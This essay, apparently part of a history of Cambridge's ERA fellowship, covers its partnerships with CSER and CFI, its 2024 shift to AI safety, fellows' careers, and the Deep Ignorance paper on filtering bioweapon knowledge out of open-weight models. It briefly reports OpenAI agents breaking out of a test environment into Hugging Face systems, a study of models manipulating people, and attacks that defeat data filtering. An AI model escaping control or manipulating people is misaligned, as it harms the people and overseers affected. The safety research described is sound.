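ERA's *2024 Mentors*, which covers 2023 and 2024, lists 12 mentors for 2023. Only Beard worked at CSER, and none worked at CFI. Three were at Rethink Priorities, which was also ERA's sponsor and gave four of the seminars, so it was involved in more parts of the programme than CSER was. Two others were doctoral students at Cambridge, one of whom, Herbie Bradley, had helped run the 2022 fellowship.

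CSER's small share matters because mentors had more influence on the research itself. According to ERA, most fellows found it considerably more valuable to discuss the substance of their project with their mentor than with their research manager. Mentors could also address the methods of a particular project, which the seminars could not.

The list leaves out at least one mentor, Carlos Gutierrez of the Future of Life Institute and the OECD, who advised Claire Dennis on a report about the role the United Nations could play in governing AI. Ten of the 12 listed mentors worked mainly on AI and none mainly on biosecurity or climate change, although the cohort had fellows in both areas. In 2022, most of the projects that CSER's mentors advised were outside AI. ERA's fellowship now deals only with AI, and if ERA left out mentors from the other fields, some of the missing mentors may well be from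 CSER.

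## Since 2024: an AI fellowship with CFI as a named partner

In 2024 ERA limited the fellowship to AI safety and governance. ERA wrote in its call for applicants that it was working "in collaboration with several research centres at the University of Cambridge" and named three: CSER, CFI and the Krueger AI Safety Lab. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger led the lab, which was part of the university's engineering department. This collaboration was new for CFI, which in 2023 had supplied none of the speakers or mentors ERA listed.

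Although its subject had changed, the programme still lasted eight weeks, and fellows still lived at Emmanuel College for free, on a salary of about £5,250 for the summer. ERA suggested projects on four kinds of risk: malicious use of AI, races between developers, failures inside organisations, and AI systems that escape human control. It pointed people who wanted to study pandemics or nuclear war to a fellowship at the University of Chicago.

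### The dispute over dropping other risks

In a note at the end of the announcement, ERA explained that it wanted to put its resources into "an increasingly capable emerging technology". Moritz von Knebel, formerly ERA's research manager for AI governance and briefly its associate director, objected in the comments that AI had already fit that description in 2023, and asked why ERA was now putting it ahead of every other risk.

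ERA gave two reasons. The first was that Cambridge was unusually strong in AI, with CFI, the Krueger lab and CSER's AI researchers, and ERA shared its office building with the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. This made it easy to find mentors and research managers. The second, which ERA considered more important, was former fellows' later work. Four of the six alumni featured on its website had continued in AI safety, and ERA thought it was harder for newcomers to have an impact in established fields such as nuclear or climate policy.

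Von Knebel replied that the centres had been there for years, and that if a good partner nearby was a reason to pick a subject, CSER was a reason to keep working on a broad set of risks. A former research manager for climate change, apparently Gideon Futerman, went further and argued that collaboration between people working on different risks, largely through CSER, set Cambridge apart. The former manager added that London might have been a better place for a fellowship on AI governance. Most of the events that the Cambridge location had made possible were not about AI, the manager said, and fellows from all areas had attended them.

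The critics were right on this point. ERA had called AI its "comparative advantage", which would mean Cambridge was better at AI relative to other places, but ERA had only shown that Cambridge was good at it. Only one of CSER's ten sessions in the 2023 seminars was about AI, which also supports the critics. ERA could have answered that its partnerships were new even if the centres were not, but that would be a good reason only if the partners contributed a lot.

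The argument from alumni was weaker still. If half of all former fellows had gone into AI safety, a random sample of six would include four or more from AI about a third of the time, and ERA did not pick its six at random. Von Knebel also recalled that the AI fellows had been more numerous and considerably more senior than the others, some with several years of work experience, and that many more jobs had opened up in AI that year. Futerman added that there had only ever been seven climate fellows. Five had taken part the previous summer, and only three of those had been free to look for work for more than three months.

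Futerman also gave a contrary figure, that three-quarters of the 2022 fellows in one of the other cause areas had since found jobs or been offered doctoral places related to AI risk, about the same rate as among that year's AI fellows. That is probably three people out of four, so it is weak evidence by itself. But it fits the career of Oscar Delaney, who studied DNA screening that summer and later moved to AI policy.

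Futerman nevertheless thought, without much confidence, that ERA had probably made the right choice, because junior people could find far more jobs in AI safety than in work on other existential risks. But many AI fellows might have got those jobs anyway, and Futerman knew of a few rejected applicants who had done something similar. Fellows in the other areas had often been less committed to existential risk beforehand, so the programme might have changed their careers more.

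ERA could have answered von Knebel better by citing urgency, which, unlike the two reasons it gave, doesn't depend on Cambridge or the alumni. It mentioned urgency only briefly in 2024 but has relied on it since. In its call for the winter 2027 cohort, ERA (2026) wrote that the next two to three years could be critical. It cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

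### What the partners supplied in 2024

ERA lists 16 mentors for 2024. Only Lorenzo Pacchiardi worked at CFI, as a research associate studying how to measure what AI systems can do. He had earlier worked on technical standards for the European Union's AI Act. Fazl Barez was affiliated with both CSER and the Krueger lab, but his main post was at Oxford. Usman Anwar was a doctoral student at Cambridge. The other 13 had no stated tie to the university. They included researchers at MIT and the UK's AI Safety Institute, two law professors, and a retired vice admiral who had commanded the US Seventh Fleet.

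By this measure, CFI supplied few of the mentors, and CSER's share was no larger than in 2023, when SJ Beard was its only listed mentor. The list has only 16 mentors for the 28 fellows in ERA's *Our Fellows*, so it may be incomplete, as the 2023 list was. Barez and Anwar also worked for ERA as research managers at some point, which would have given them more influence on the programme than a weekly call with one fellow.

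The Krueger lab had a more visible link to the fellows. Three of the eight in technical AI safety, Karim Abdel Sadek, Itamar Pres and Joschka Braun, were interns there. Abdel Sadek worked on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it later. Pres and Braun both studied activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by adjusting its internal signals as it runs. It is unclear whether ERA and the lab arranged the internships together, but the presence of three interns with closely related interests looks more like a working partnership than anything CFI or CSER visibly contributed that summer.

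Krueger left Cambridge for the University of Montreal, where he has held a Canadian research chair since 2025, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. His profile at Mila, Montreal's AI institute (*David Scott Krueger*), still lists CSER as an affiliation. It is unclear what became of the lab's Cambridge side. David Williams-King, one of ERA's current research managers, has worked with Krueger, so ERA still has a personal connection to him.

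### CFI's part since then

ERA no longer describes its partners as it did in 2024. Its announcement of the summer 2025 programme named no Cambridge centre. That September, ERA promised future staff "strong ties to the University of Cambridge" in a recruitment document, *Join the Team* (2025), but its examples of where mentors came from were the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Google DeepMind.

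In January 2026, ERA's website listed two partners, CFI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and no longer listed CSER or the Krueger lab. The partners appeared on ERA's *Technical AI Governance Forum* page, which also advertised a conference from the previous August, so the two may have been partners only in that event. A general partnership is more likely, because their names follow a description of ERA's work as a whole. By December 2026, the text of ERA's "about" page named no Cambridge centre and mentioned only partnering with "universities, research institutes, governments and frontier AI organisations", although the page may still have shown partners' logos.

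CFI does not appear to have published its own account of the partnership. ERA has not published the names of its mentors for 2025 or 2026, or of its more than 30 speakers in 2025, and CFI researchers may well have been among them. The best remaining evidence is the fellows' profiles, which show students moving from CFI to ERA.

| Cohort | Dates | Fellows | Studied at CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1 July to 23 August | 28 | 2 |
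| Summer 2025 | 29 June to 24 August | 30 | 3 |
| Winter 2026 | 2 February to 27 March | 26 | 0 |
| Summer 2026 | 6 July to 11 September | 24 | 1 (probably) |
| Winter 2027 | 18 January to 26 March | 30–35 planned | – |

Most of the six took Cambridge's master's degree in the ethics of AI, which CFI teaches. Edward Kembery and Jai Patel had finished theirs before the 2024 fellowship. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists three more. Ben Slater, a doctoral student who split his time between CFI and two other departments, tested how language models might manipulate people by using an understanding of their beliefs. Jake Charnock studied how governments could require companies to give outsiders controlled access to advanced models. One type of American law rewards private citizens for suing on the government's behalf, and Liam Epstein looked at extending it to help enforce export controls. Mia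 Baker, listed in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, is the probable sixth and had just finished the university's ethics of AI master's.

Six out of 108 fellows is about one in 18, a noticeable share for a single small centre. But that share could arise without a partnership, since CFI's students live in Cambridge and study the subject the fellowship covers. Other Cambridge fellows came from economics, engineering and philosophy, none of which ERA called a partner. No profile in ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* mentions CFI, though Ben Robinson was taking a Cambridge master's in global risk and resilience, a subject close to CSER's.

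Some CFI students have stayed on at ERA. Charnock is now one of seven research managers for the main fellowship, and so helps choose mentors for others. ERA's office manager is taking the same master's degree, and a programme associate also studies AI ethics at Cambridge.

### The programme now

ERA has run a winter cohort as well as a summer one since 2026, and in summer 2026 it lengthened the programme from eight weeks to ten. The university did at least a little to advertise the fellowship. *ERA*, a notice on the website of C2D3, a Cambridge data science centre, invited applications for that summer.

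For winter 2027, ERA plans to take eight to twelve fellows in each of its three streams. They will not get the free rooms that the winter 2026 cohort still had. With seven research managers, each would look after about five fellows. ERA had expected a much heavier load in September 2025, when it told candidates for the job that they might oversee up to 15 projects.

Competition for places seems to have grown. An unsuccessful applicant for winter 2026, commenting on the call from ERA (2025), understood that more than 3,000 people had applied for 30 places. ERA has not confirmed this. If it is right, about 100 people applied for each place, compared with 27 in 2022.

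Since the dispute in 2024, ERA has widened its work again, but only to topics connected to AI. Plan Canada's *ERA:AI Fellowship Summer 2026*, a copy of ERA's notice, mentions a separate fellowship on AI and biosecurity, running on the same dates as the main one. Another programme, FASR, deals with AI security, including tools that use a data centre's hardware to check whether its owner is keeping to an agreement. Together, these two programmes have nine research managers, more than the main fellowship. Nuclear expertise has also returned, now applied to AI. Christina Krawec, who used to work at the International Atomic Energy Agency, spent the summer of 2025 studying which of the agency's inspection methods could work for AI, and is now a research manager.

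### Where the fellows went

ERA lists 27 former fellows and the organisations they went to. The most common are the Centre for the Governance of AI, with four people, and the UK AI Security Institute, with three. Others went to RAND, Apollo Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nobody on the list works at CSER or CFI, which suggests that the fellowship has not been a route into either centre.

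The list covers at most one in seven of the more than 200 people ERA has supported, and ERA chose whom to include. The fellowship also had little to do with some of the outcomes. Carson Ezell appears under Harvard University, where he was already an undergraduate when he became a fellow. Alejandro Ortega appears under Apollo Research, but he was about to start a placement there, according to his fellowship profile. ERA lists Claire Dennis under the Centre for the Governance of AI, but states further up the same page that she now works on AI governance at Microsoft.

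A few fellows have said more directly what difference the programme made. Iyngkarran Kumar, who studied potential cyberattacks by advanced AI systems in 2023, later became a research assistant at the Transformative Futures Institute. He told ERA it was "highly likely that I would not be working in my current position" without the fellowship, and credited the people he had met through it, including his mentor, research manager and the other fellows. Kumar is well placed to know how he found that job, but the fellowship's counterfactual impact depends on what job he would have found without it, which he can't know.

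### Kyle O'Brien and *Deep Ignorance*

Kyle O'Brien's is the best documented recent case. He worked as an engineer at Microsoft for five years, doing AI research on nights and weekends, until the company laid him off in early 2025. He then worked under contract with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, and joined ERA's summer cohort at the end of June. Six weeks later he and nine colleagues published a paper on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

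Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge is still in it, and someone with a copy can train the refusals away. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material useful for biological weapons filtered out. The filtered models did little better than guessing on tests of such knowledge, and were about as good as the others on general knowledge. The team then trained the filtered models, as an attacker might, on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) from biology documents relevant to weapons. The models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered ones. Filtering failed when an attacker put the missing information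 into the prompt, and no defence the team tried withstood that attack combined with further training.

A 2025 fellow, evidently O'Brien, says in a testimonial on ERA's website that ERA had "a big counterfactual impact on Deep Ignorance and our dissemination strategy". He credits his research manager, the speakers and the other fellows, whose advice made him concentrate on getting the work to people at leading AI companies. He doesn't mention CFI, CSER or his mentor.

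ERA therefore mostly helped the team spread its results. O'Brien had done at least part of the research before he arrived, and at ERA he worked on a different project, about making a model forget dangerous knowledge during training. He also already knew people in ERA's network, since three of his co-authors, Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and Tomek Korbak, had been ERA mentors in earlier years. He later called the fellowship his "gateway" into full-time research on AI safety, although his ERA profile says he had begun working on it full-time after losing his job at Microsoft.

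The fellowship's effect on O'Brien's next job is clearer, because his employer reports it too. He became a research manager for ERA's winter 2026 cohort and a founding member of staff at Geodesic Research, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge. According to Geodesic, the fellowship connected its team with him and with Nathalie Kirch, a 2024 fellow. Cameron Tice, one of Geodesic's directors, is a former ERA research manager, according to a funding page on Manifund. Geodesic has also hired Nathaniel Mitrani, a winter 2026 fellow, but he had interned there before joining ERA. Geodesic traces his connection to a talk at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which a list of alumni and their employers would not show.

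O'Brien has since become less happy with the paper. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026), he worries that it painted a "too rosy picture" of filtering and that companies now treat filtering as a robust solution, even though attackers can get round it. When a commenter said that companies advertising filtering mostly have "garbage" models, he offered Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the powerful Kimi models, as a possible counterexample. There is no evidence that Moonshot got the idea from *Deep Ignorance*. But O'Brien had credited ERA with advising him to bring the paper to companies' attention, and if they took too much comfort from it, ERA's help may have done some harm as well as good.

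ERA chose its success stories from fellows whose careers had gone well. It had already selected those fellows from hundreds or thousands of applicants, partly for their promise, so many would probably have done well without the fellowship. In one recruitment document, ERA claimed "high counterfactual impact" on careers and asked its next programme manager to develop ways of measuring the programme's effectiveness. One obvious way would be to compare the careers of fellows who narrowly got in with those of applicants who reached the last interview and narrowly missed a place. ERA has not published such a comparison, though it should have had plenty of applicants for one.
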